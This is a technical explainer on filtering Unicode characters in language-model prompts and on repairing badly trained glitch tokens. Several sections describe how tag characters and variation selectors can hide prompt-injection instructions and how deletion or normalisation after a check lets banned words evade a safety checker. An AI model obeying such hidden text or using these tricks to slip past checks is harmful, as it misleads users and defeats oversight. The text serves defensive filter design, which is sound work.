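Bray and Hoffman wrote *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets* for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. They list the code points that can never represent useful text, which they call "problematic". These include noncharacters, surrogates and most control codes. Surrogates aren't allowed in UTF-8, but JSON lets a sender write one as an escape such as \uDEAD, which some programs silently turn into invalid UTF-8. Bray and Hoffman consider it reasonable either to reject text containing problematic code points or to replace those code points.

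Unicode inherited 65 control codes from older standards. Bray and Hoffman count only the line break, carriage return and tab as useful. The other 62 are mostly obsolete, and some often get into text through programming errors because their code points are small numbers such as 0 and 1. Land and Bartolo found that most of GPT-2's control-character tokens look untrained, which is another reason to keep these characters out of prompts.

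Deleting all 62 can still damage text. One of them, U+0085, marks the end of a line in text from some IBM mainframes. If a filter deletes it, the last word of each line runs into the first word of the next, so "total" and "amount" become "totalamount". Replacing it with an ordinary line break avoids this.

The escape character (U+001B) begins a longer command, and a filter should remove the whole command. Programs often colour terminal output with an escape character followed by ordinary characters such as "[31m", which means red. A filter that deletes only the escape character leaves "[31m" in the text, and an AI agent that reads terminal output would receive many such fragments.

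### Private-use characters

Private-use characters are candidates for removal because a model usually can't know what they mean, and some of the byte tokens that encode them get little training. But Bray and Hoffman don't list these characters as problematic code points, because people may have agreed on what they mean.

Deleting a private-use character does little harm if it is a decorative icon, but can ruin a word if it stands for letters. A document that stores "final" as a private-use ligature followed by "nal" would lose the word's first two letters. A scholar's transcription of a medieval manuscript could lose letters throughout. A filter on a model's output would also break OpenAI's citations, because deleting the three private-use markers leaves "citeturn0file1" in the answer.

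A developer who knows where a text came from can often convert or explain its private-use characters instead of deleting them. The Unicode Consortium suggests that users exchange data describing what their private-use characters mean. A publisher could use this data to map bullets and ligatures to standard characters. For letters with no standard equivalent, the publisher could write out each letter's name or include the definitions in the prompt.

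If the source is unknown, replacing the character with a visible code point is usually the best choice. In "[U+F001]nal report", the code point marks where a character is missing, and the surrounding text may be enough for the model to identify it. The original character would mark the same place, but with tokens the model may have seen less often in training. Nobody seems to have tested which version models understand better.

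### Tags and variation selectors

The case for removal is strongest for tag characters. Most of them correspond to English letters, digits and punctuation, so someone can write a complete English sentence that is invisible on screen. Removing them does little harm except to a few emoji. For example, the flags of England and Wales would become the same black flag.

A filter can remove hidden sentences without damaging flags by checking the context. In March 2026, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed that Unicode define when an invisible character is "misplaced". Among their criteria are:

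- a tag character outside a valid emoji sequence
- a variation selector that doesn't follow a character it could modify
- the same invisible character twice in a row, except for tags
- a combining grapheme joiner that isn't between letters or combining marks

One recommendation is that software show a misplaced character as the missing-character symbol, rather than interpret or ignore it. One reason given is that hidden characters can be used for prompt injection, in which text from an outside source gives a model unwanted instructions. In a prompt, the closest equivalent to showing the symbol is to write out the character's code point.

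The proposal arose because other organisations wanted to use variation selectors to attach invisible data to text. There are 256 general-purpose selectors, one for each possible byte value, so a run of them can store any file. Under the proposed rules, only the first selector in such a run could be in a valid position. For example, if "A" is followed by selector 2 and then selector 1, selector 1 is misplaced.

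Someone could still get past this filter by hiding one byte after each letter of a visible sentence. A single selector after an ordinary letter isn't misplaced, even if Unicode defines no effect for that combination, because a later version might define one. A stricter filter would allow only the combinations that Unicode lists, but it would need regular updates. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* announced 27 new combinations, 17 of them for the strokes that make up Chinese characters.

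Deleting every variation selector would prevent anyone from hiding data in them. Most emoji would only lose their colour in some fonts, but the damage would be greater for Mongolian and for some Japanese and Chinese names. A translation service might accept the risk of hidden data to preserve those names, whereas a program that reads only English invoices has little reason to.

### Joiners and other layout characters

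Joiners can hide data too, but some languages need them for ordinary words. In Sinhala, for example, the usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a joiner, and without it the first letters no longer combine.

In their October 2026 study of hidden watermarks, Nemecek and colleagues inserted invisible characters between letters without changing how the text looks. In most scripts they used four: the zero width space, the word joiner, the joiner and the non-joiner. They left out the joiner and non-joiner in Arabic script and in Indian and related scripts that form conjuncts (combined consonants), because these characters change how letters join.

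This supports keeping joiners in those scripts, though the evidence is only about how the text looks. Nemecek and colleagues relied on existing knowledge of the scripts and didn't measure how often deleting a joiner changes a word's meaning or confuses a model. They also assumed that copying and pasting may remove invisible characters, although some programs keep them. Some Persian and Sinhala text has therefore probably lost its joiners before it reaches a model, and a filter can't restore them.

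The study's choice also suggests that a filter can usually remove a joiner between two Latin letters, where it rarely has an effect that readers would notice. The filter should keep joiners between letters in Arabic and conjunct-forming scripts, and in emoji.

The Unicode Consortium advises programs that search text or check spelling to ignore joiners when comparing words, except where a script uses them to distinguish words. These programs can remove the joiners from a temporary copy and leave the document unchanged. A moderation program can do the same when it looks for banned words.

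Developers should be careful with filters that delete all "format characters", the Unicode class that contains joiners and tags. This class includes some visible characters, such as the Arabic year sign (U+0601), which is drawn under the digits of a year. The filter would also remove direction controls, which mixed Arabic and English text may need, but it would miss variation selectors, which belong to a different class.

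### Should a model receive characters that users can't see?

One view is that characters which users can't see or interpret shouldn't reach a model. The best argument is that people can take responsibility only for text they can read. Someone who pastes a web page into a chat approves the words they see on the screen, but not an instruction hidden between them. A reviewer who later reads the log won't notice the instruction either.

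Invisible characters can hide a lot of text. Nemecek and colleagues leave each gap between two characters empty or fill it with one of four invisible characters, which gives five choices, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, per gap. A page of 2,000 characters can therefore hide about 4,600 bits, enough for 575 English letters. Putting several invisible characters in each gap can hide much more. A strict list of permitted characters would block this, along with tricks that nobody has discovered yet, and most English-speaking users would lose almost nothing.

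The opposing view is that private agreements are legitimate and blanket removal harms languages with little support. Unicode created private-use characters for people to exchange. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Conformance*, a chapter of the standard, deleting or replacing characters that a program doesn't interpret changes the text's interpretation. The standard doesn't forbid this, but developers can't then claim that their program preserves the text's meaning.

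Visibility is also a poor test of whether a character matters, since a non-joiner is invisible but can distinguish two words. Removing characters also harms some languages more than others. Benton and Kirov found that words with private-use letters can be a sign of an under-represented language, but a developer who tests a filter in English may find no problems. If developers remove such text from training data, models don't learn the characters, which then gives developers a reason to remove them from prompts too.

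The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the danger comes mainly from invisible characters that don't affect the visible text, while the languages need ones that do. A filter that checks the context can tell most of these cases apart, and writing out the remaining characters as code points reveals a hidden message without destroying it.

A hidden message can still do harm after it is made visible. The last two digits of a tag's code point are the code of the hidden letter, so U+E0067 stands for "g" (67 in ASCII). A capable model might decode a series of these and follow the instruction. An agent that can make payments should therefore reject input with a hidden message, even if that occasionally blocks a legitimate document. For a service that translates or transcribes minority languages, rejecting input does more harm, and a message that gets through can usually do less damage.

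### How deletion creates new text

Deleting a character, like deleting invalid bytes, joins the text on either side. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a system that blocks the word "delete". Someone sends "deXlete", where X stands for a noncharacter. The system finds no forbidden word and lets the text through, but a later program deletes X, producing "delete". Deleting U+FEFF, the byte order mark, can similarly join two harmless halves into "javascript" in a web link.

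This example comes from *Unicode Security Considerations*, a technical report that the Unicode Consortium stopped maintaining in 2014. Newer standards replace parts of it, but its advice on deletion is still sound. Some versions of Unicode before 5.2 explicitly allowed programs to delete noncharacters. The standard no longer allows this and now includes a warning about the security problem.

Sivonen (2018), a Mozilla engineer, objected in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements* that the standard still gave "filtering the code unit out" as an example of how to treat invalid bytes. He considered this more dangerous than reporting an error or inserting a marker such as U+FFFD.

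Deleting characters can also run a note into the text it annotates. Unicode has three annotation characters (U+FFF9 to U+FFFB), which can attach a note to a word, such as the pronunciation of a Japanese name. If a filter deletes only these three characters, the name Tokyo annotated with its pronunciation becomes 東京とうきょう, which reads as "TokyoTokyo". The Unicode Consortium warns that with other notes, the result may even have the opposite meaning. It advises programs that receive plain text either to keep all the characters or to remove the note along with its markers.

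### Shifted positions and mismatched copies

Many programs refer to parts of a text by position, and filtering changes the positions. Suppose a privacy tool records a phone number at characters 40 to 50. If a filter then deletes three invisible characters near the start, the number moves to characters 37 to 47. A program that blacks out characters 40 to 50 leaves the first three digits exposed and hides the three characters after the number.

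Replacing each removed character with a single placeholder keeps the rest of the text at the same positions, at least when the program counts characters rather than bytes. Mapping characters to others or writing out their code points can shift those positions, and normalisation can shift them even further. NFKC expands the Arabic ligature U+FDFA, a single character for a religious phrase, to 18 characters, and from 3 bytes to 33 in UTF-8. A program that needs positions in both the original and the changed text has to record which original character each new one came from.

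A more serious problem arises when a safety checker and the model receive different versions of the text, so both need to receive exactly the same version. If the checker gets the original and the model gets a filtered copy, filtering may create a banned word after the check, as in the "deXlete" example. If the checker gets the filtered copy and the model gets the original, the model might follow a hidden message that was removed from the checker's copy.

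Normalising after a check causes the same problem. A checker that looks for "delete" won't find it in "ⓓⓔⓛⓔⓣⓔ", but NFKC then turns the circled letters into the plain word.

### The order of cleaning steps

Filtering should normally come before normalisation. Otherwise, deleting an invisible character that separates a letter from its accent can leave text that is no longer in NFC. Safety checks belong at the end, after every step that can change the text. A reasonable order is:

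1. Save the original bytes, together with their source.
2. Decode the bytes as UTF-8, and reject or replace any that are invalid.
3. Apply the rules for each class of character.
4. Assemble the complete prompt and normalise it.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps, and reject the input if the text changes again.
6. Run the safety checks, and give the model exactly the text that passed them.

The fifth step tests for a property called idempotence, which means that applying a process twice gives the same result as applying it once:

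f(f(x)) = f(x)

A filter that removes the word "delete" in a single pass can leave text that a second pass would change. For example, it turns "dedeletelete" into "delete". The Unicode Consortium warns that this can be a severe security problem if programmers assume one pass is enough. Rejecting such input is safer than repeating the filter until nothing changes, because legitimate text should rarely need a second pass.

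If a model behaves strangely, investigators need the saved original input. A cleaned copy won't show whether the input contained a hidden message or whether the filter itself caused the problem. Investigators need the original bytes because a screenshot or a copy pasted into another program may omit invisible characters. The tool they use to read the log should show every unusual code point.

A program that edits files should also work from the original. Otherwise an agent asked to correct one spelling mistake in a Persian document might save the filtered version and remove every non-joiner from the file.

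### Why character filters miss rare tokens

None of these rules would catch "fortawesome" or " SolidGoldMagikarp". Even an ASCII-only filter would let them through, because they are rare tokens made of common characters.

Filtering can introduce a rare token, as NFKC can. If a web page has a soft hyphen in the middle of "fortawesome", removing it corrects the spelling but turns the word into a single token that Qwen3.8 handles badly.

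A developer could instead keep a list of known glitch tokens and reject any prompt that contains one. This would block legitimate names, such as the username " gmaxwell", and questions about installing Font Awesome. It would also block people who run into a glitch token and ask for help with it.

The number of false alarms depends on how the developer builds the list. Li and colleagues' glitch tokens made up 2.1% to 3.4% of the text they examined. If such tokens were spread evenly, the chance that a prompt of 100 tokens contained none of them would be:

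(1 − 0.021)^100 ≈ 0.12

The list would therefore reject about 88% of such prompts, or about 97% at the higher rate. The real share would be somewhat lower because the same rare words tend to appear together, but still far too high. A list based on Land and Bartolo's stricter test would cause fewer false alarms but miss tokens that a model sometimes miscopies.

The list also has to match the tokenizer. A list made for GPT-2 would block " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-4, which can handle the name. Checking for strings instead of token numbers would block even more harmless text, because a search for "SolidGoldMagikarp" also matches "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", which even GPT-2's tokenizer splits into other tokens.

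Blocking may be reasonable for reserved tokens, which have no use in a user's text. For ordinary names, a developer can use a list of suspect tokens to trigger a check of the model's answer. If a prompt contains a suspect product code, for instance, the program can compare the code in the answer with the original and save it to the database only if they match.

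## Can rare tokens be repaired instead of filtered?

Filters and blocklists do not deal well with tokens such as "fortawesome", so developers can try to prevent badly learned tokens during training or change how a finished model handles them.

### Prevention

The most important preventive step is to build the tokenizer from the model's training text, processed in the same way. The best evidence for this is still Land and Bartolo's comparison of models that share a tokenizer, though it doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

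Checking for unreachable tokens takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reports 224 of them among the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2. Removing them saves space but won't make the model more reliable.

Land and Bartolo also suggested limiting how much a single document can add to a pair's count. *From Where Words Come* (2026) supports this with evidence from program code. The researchers trained an ordinary BPE tokenizer and counted how many software projects contained each merge. Merges found in only a few projects mostly produced under-trained tokens. For example, "FHIR", "PHPFHIR" and "HPFHIRConstants" all came from one PHP project. Some of these tokens appeared within the first 5,000 merges, so cutting the end of the vocabulary would not remove them. The proposed tokenizer favours merges that many projects share, but this rule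 would miss a few under-trained tokens that did occur in many projects.

Merge fragments need a different solution. *Pruned BPE* (2026) learns merges in the usual way, then selects which tokens the model will receive. In the small vocabulary built from "zinc", "tin" and "gold", the tokenizer could still use "in" and "zin" as steps towards longer tokens, but these fragments would no longer take up rows in the embedding table. The developer could give those rows to more useful tokens.

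Deleting a fragment together with its merge rule is riskier. If a developer removed "in" because it never appears in the final sample, the tokenizer could no longer build "zin", "zinc" or "tin". *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) avoids this by removing only tokens that aren't part of any longer token, so it can't remove "zin" while "zinc" remains.

Another approach is to give the fragments some training. With a technique called BPE-dropout, the tokenizer randomly skips merges while preparing the training text. "Zinc" normally takes three merges, and the tokenizer stops at zin·c if it performs the first two and skips the third. If it skips each merge with probability *p*, the chance of this is

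P(zin·c) = (1 − p)² p

With *p* = 0.1, the model would receive the token "zin" in about 8% of the occurrences of "zinc". This wouldn't help with " SolidGoldMagikarp" if the name is missing from the training text.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that training on varied ways of splitting text into tokens makes models better at handling unusual splits, including those chosen to cause errors, without extra computation when the model runs. DeepSeek's developers similarly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks at random when training DeepSeek-V3, but Zheng and colleagues note that the developers published no comparison with a model trained without this step. This evidence covers only unusual splits of ordinary text, so we can't tell from it how many glitch tokens the technique would prevent.

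More training may also help. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 glitch tokens in the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct and 1,020 in version 0.3. They attribute the drop to larger and broader training data.

### Repairs inside the model

A model's layers contain units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number called an activation for every token. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the activations for 6,425 glitch tokens in Llama 2 7B with those for an equal number of normal tokens. The differences were largest in the later layers.

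Their repair program first looks for neurons that are active for more than 99% of a sample of normal tokens, and neurons that are active for none of them. When the model processes a glitch token, the program raises the activations of the first group and reduces those of the second:

a_i → a_i + β  (normally active)

a_i → a_i / α  (normally inactive)

It calculates β and α from the average differences between glitch tokens and normal ones. In Llama 2, it makes these changes only in layers 19 to 28, because changing the last few layers made the repair less effective.

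Zhang and colleagues report that this repaired an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens across five models. The method applies the same β and α to every glitch token, so it can't supply the letters a particular token contains. It probably works only when the model has learned something about the token and the unusual activations interfere with using that knowledge.

The program also has to intervene while the model is running, which slows the model down. Fan and colleagues found that Llama 2 wrote 66 tokens per second normally and 12 with a simple version of GlitchProber. Tang and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 9%, so the effect depends heavily on the implementation. More worryingly, Yi 6B's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 40.7% to 11.2% with GlitchProber, although the other four models' scores changed little.

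GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, rewrites the token's embedding instead. It mixes the embedding with those of one to ten normal tokens nearby, and accepts the change only if the model then passes behavioural tests. In simplified form, the new embedding is

e_new = (1 − w) e + w n

where e is the old embedding, n is the average of the neighbours, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The method needs no training and doesn't slow the model down afterwards. However, the neighbours of an untrained embedding may have nothing to do with the token's spelling or meaning, so mixing them in can't be expected to supply what the model never learned. In a model with tied embeddings, the edit also changes how the model scores the token for output.

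GlitchCleaner trains a small addition to the model. Fan and colleagues leave the original weights alone and add two narrow matrices, A and B, alongside some of the larger ones:

W_new = W + λ (s/r) AB

Here W is an original matrix, r is the width of the addition and s is a scaling factor. Fan and colleagues set both r and s to 4. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so other prompts go through the original model. A typical matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45 million. The addition has only 4 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 60,416 entries.

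Fan and colleagues trained the addition on requests to repeat glitch tokens, paired with the correct answers. It then repaired 86.88% of the tokens on average. This test is generous because the training examples used the same tokens and wording as the request that had identified them, so a model could pass partly by memorising the answers. The addition hardly changed scores on general benchmarks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of examples lowered the average maths score from 31.4% to 25.5%.

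### Why a different split can work

GlitchProber, GlitchEdit and GlitchCleaner change the model or intervene in its calculations, which a company may not want to do to a model it has already tested and deployed. Retokenization changes only the token IDs that the model receives. For example, "fortawesome" could enter the model as the tokens "fort" and "awesome", which decode to the same bytes.

This can also help the model write the string, because it can copy two common tokens instead of producing one that training has pushed towards low scores.

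The approach depends on models understanding text split in ways their tokenizer would never produce. Zheng and colleagues found that chat models usually understand such text, and traced this ability to instruction tuning, the stage in which developers train a model to answer requests. Before that stage, a model given text split into single characters often wrote nonsense such as "Yoou" and "haviin".

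The untuned models recognised the words. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat an unusually split word and correct any typos, the untuned version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the chat version 92.0%. But both did little better than chance at distinguishing such a word from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues think that the untuned model continues the text as if it contained misspellings, while the chat model has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like. A small model they trained on requests and answers without markers separating the two didn't learn to do this.

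Splitting text into tokens in an unusual way can improve results. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right description of a piece of code 68.6% of the time with the normal split and 82.9% when it received the text character by character. Its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped from the right, as people group thousands.

These results are for English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested models in 27 languages on six tasks. When text was split into tokens at random, Llama 3.1 8B lost about 24% of its normal performance, Qwen3 8B 11% and Gemma 3 12B 10%. Most of the loss persisted when the new split had almost the same number of tokens as the usual one, so longer input doesn't explain most of it.

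Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to reduce the problem by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on English science questions, with up to 30 copies of each question split in different ways. Accuracy on randomly split questions rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but accuracy on normally split questions rose too, so the relative loss from random splitting stayed at about 8.6%. Training on 30 identical copies of each question raised accuracy on the random splits to 73.7%, which suggests that most of the gain came from training on the questions themselves.

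A repair should do much less damage than Ghosh and Jyothi's change, because it needs to change only the affected token, while they changed how the whole prompt was split into tokens. Their results are still a reason to test repairs separately in each language.

### Why deleting merge rules fails

The simplest way to retokenize a glitch token is to delete the merge rule that creates it. Tang and colleagues tried this for every glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B. It fixed 40.73% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.48% of the normal ones. Because the vocabulary has far more normal tokens, this did more harm than good:

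- 29,451 × 0.4073 ≈ 12,000 tokens fixed
- 218,869 × 0.0648 ≈ 14,200 tokens broken

The share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary therefore rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

The glitch token "rastructure" illustrates the cause. The tokenizer has to form it before it can build "Infrastructure", a token the model handles well. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on it.

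Deleting more rules, so that the glitch tokens break into smaller pieces, didn't solve the problem. In Qwen3.8-27B, a second level of deletion raised the share of fixed tokens to 44.23%, but a third lowered it to 38.61%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the second level was worse than the first and the third slightly better. Damage to normal tokens increased with each level in both models.

### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

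Tang and colleagues developed GlitchPatch in response to these results, and it leaves the merge rules unchanged. After the tokenizer produces its normal output, a separate program replaces the numbers of known glitch tokens. Because the replacement happens after tokenization, "Infrastructure" stays a single token.

The developer prepares a table of replacements in advance, in four steps.

The program first looks for every sequence of normal tokens that decodes to the same bytes as the glitch token. An 11-letter word such as "fortawesome" can be split at ten places, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways to divide it. A division is a candidate only if all its pieces are in the vocabulary and passed the glitch tests.

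The pieces don't have to come from the token's own merge history. Restricting the search to that history reduced the share of tokens fixed in Qwen3.8-27B from 87.50% to 73.82%.

**2. Rank them cheaply.** The program estimates how often the model fails on each piece and on each pair of neighbouring pieces, then calculates a score for the path *p*:

J(p) = Σ f(piece) + 0.5 Σ f(pair) + 0.02 Δ

Here f is the failure rate and Δ is the number of tokens added. Lower scores are better. Suppose one path has two pieces, and the model fails a third of its tests on the second piece and on the pair. Its score is 0.33 + 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.52. A path of three pieces with no failures scores 0.04, so it ranks higher despite being longer. The program keeps the eight best paths.

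**3. Test the model's behaviour.** The model has to pass three basic tests with the new path. It then answers 12 questions about repeating, spelling and measuring the string, which give the path's utility:

U = N_fix / 12 − 2 N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 Δ / 8

N_fix is the number of questions the model got wrong with the original token and now gets right, N_reg is the number it got right and now gets wrong, and m₊ is the number it got right originally. Suppose the model originally answered four questions correctly. A path that adds two tokens and fixes six answers without making any correct answer wrong has a utility of 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. If it also makes one of the four correct answers wrong, the utility falls to −0.005. The program selects the path with the highest utility, if that utility exceeds 0.05.

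**4. Confirm the choice.** The model must pass four more tests with the selected path. If it fails any, the program keeps the original token. It doesn't try the second-best path, because repeated attempts would make a poor path more likely to pass by luck.

When a user sends a prompt, the program only has to look up each token number in the table. It never adds more than eight tokens for one glitch token. The text itself doesn't change, so safety checks still run on exactly what the user wrote, and logs still record it.

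### Results

Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with the three internal repairs. The fix rates, preparation times and slowdowns are averages for ten models, and the accuracy on practical tasks is an average for five:

| Method | Glitch tokens fixed | Accuracy on practical tasks | Preparation time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 45.2% | – | – |
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 46.8% | 2.2 hours | 9.2% |
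| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 51.9% | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 57.9% | 10.4 hours | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 67.8% | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because it never replaces them. The other methods also broke very few (at most 713 in all ten models combined), so GlitchPatch's main advantages are that it fixes more tokens and doesn't alter the model.

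GlitchPatch's developers also wrote the tests that define a glitch token and a successful repair. The questions used to select a path are worded differently from the final ones but test the same skills. Splitting any string into smaller pieces can also make it easier to spell or count, but this doesn't explain most of the success, because GlitchPatch still fixed 82.2% of the tokens that had failed the repetition test.

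GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner did considerably worse here than in their developers' own tests. The extra spelling and counting tasks don't explain this, since both methods did slightly worse still on the tokens that had failed repetition. The newer models and stricter scoring may have contributed. The test requests were also worded differently from GlitchCleaner's original training examples. An independent comparison would be useful, particularly since many of the same people developed GlitchPatch and GlitchEdit.

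The practical tasks are better evidence of usefulness. With GlitchPatch, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 69.3% on questions about named things, from 39.5% to 65.7% on exact copying, and from 52.6% to 68.3% on completing code. About a third of the answers were still wrong, though some of those errors may be due to the difficulty of the tasks.

In another test, which involved no spelling or counting, Tang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens that followed a glitch token in a passage. Those tokens were identical with and without the repair, so any improvement had to come from better understanding of the earlier text. Prediction error fell by 3.8% on average. This is a small effect, but one would expect a single word to have limited influence on the next 32 tokens.

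Repair rarely matters for ordinary benchmark questions. Of 31,640 attempts at general questions, maths problems and programming tasks by the ten models, 595 involved a detected glitch token and 489 triggered a replacement. GlitchPatch corrected five answers and made two correct ones wrong. Most tokens that fail the tests therefore do little harm unless the task depends on the exact string. A company that processes product codes or field names has much more to gain from repair than one whose users mostly ask general questions.

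Tang and colleagues also report that repair reduced the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests containing glitch tokens. In their tests, the rate fell from 96.36% to 2.87% with GlitchEdit and, in a different test, from 23.4% to 6.1% with GlitchPatch.

### Tokens that retokenization can't repair

In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 glitch tokens (5%) have no alternative path, mostly because they are too short to divide. For example, if a model has learned little about the single byte EE, the first byte of the private-use character U+E200, no other token can replace it. A private-use character with its own token, such as U+EFC0 in Mistral's vocabulary, can in principle be split into three bytes, but this gives the model no information about what the character means.

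Tokens with more alternative paths are easier to repair. In Qwen3.8-27B, GlitchPatch repaired 85.4% of tokens with one to three alternative paths and 98.7% of tokens with more than 50.

GlitchPatch also skips any token on which the model fails all 12 selection questions, because its formula divides by m₊, which is zero for those tokens. They make up only about 0.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, or roughly 30, but they may well be among the worst. A different formula could include them.

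The replacement table works only for one version of one model. After fine-tuning or any other change to the weights or tokenizer, the developer has to build a new table. Building one took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Every method in the comparison used the same list of glitch tokens, so these times probably don't include finding the tokens.

Using the table also requires control over which token numbers enter the model. A company that runs its own model has this control, but a customer who sends text to a commercial service normally doesn't. The customer can write "fort awesome" with a space, but that changes the text and would break an installation command.

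### Do models that read bytes avoid the problem?

A simpler idea is to split every glitch token into single characters or bytes. Tang and colleagues tested this on three models, and it fixed at most 54% of the tokens, even with no limit on length. These models were trained mainly on larger tokens, so they had little exposure to text split this way.

A model that always reads bytes gets that practice. It needs only 256 entries for text, plus a few special markers, so it has no leftover fragments such as "rastructure" and no username with its own badly trained embedding. It reads " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a series of familiar letters. The byte version of Qwen3.8 27B in *One Byte, One Token* spells better, which supports this. It also lost knowledge about Chinese characters, perhaps because it was converted from a finished model instead of reading bytes from the start.

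However, some byte sequences are still rare. A model may have received the byte EE many times in training but never the sequence EE 88 80, which encodes U+E200. Even if it can copy those bytes perfectly, it can't identify them as the start of a citation unless its training or the surrounding text shows this. Likewise, a model trained on no text about Font Awesome can spell "fortawesome" correctly but misinterpret it as the name of a game about forts.

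Some of the 256 byte entries can also be under-trained, including the 13 that valid UTF-8 never uses and rare ones such as F4. They are few enough that a developer can check each one and add examples of the valid ones to the training text. This is impractical for the tens of thousands of glitch tokens in some current vocabularies.

The main drawback is that text takes up more positions. "Fortawesome" takes up 11 instead of one, and the flag of England takes up 28. A standard model compares each position with all earlier ones, so a text with four times as many positions needs about 16 times as many comparisons. Designers can reduce the number of comparisons by having the model group bytes into larger units internally. If the model learns those groups from its training text, unusual strings could again end up in groups that it handles badly, though it would still have their individual bytes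 to work from.
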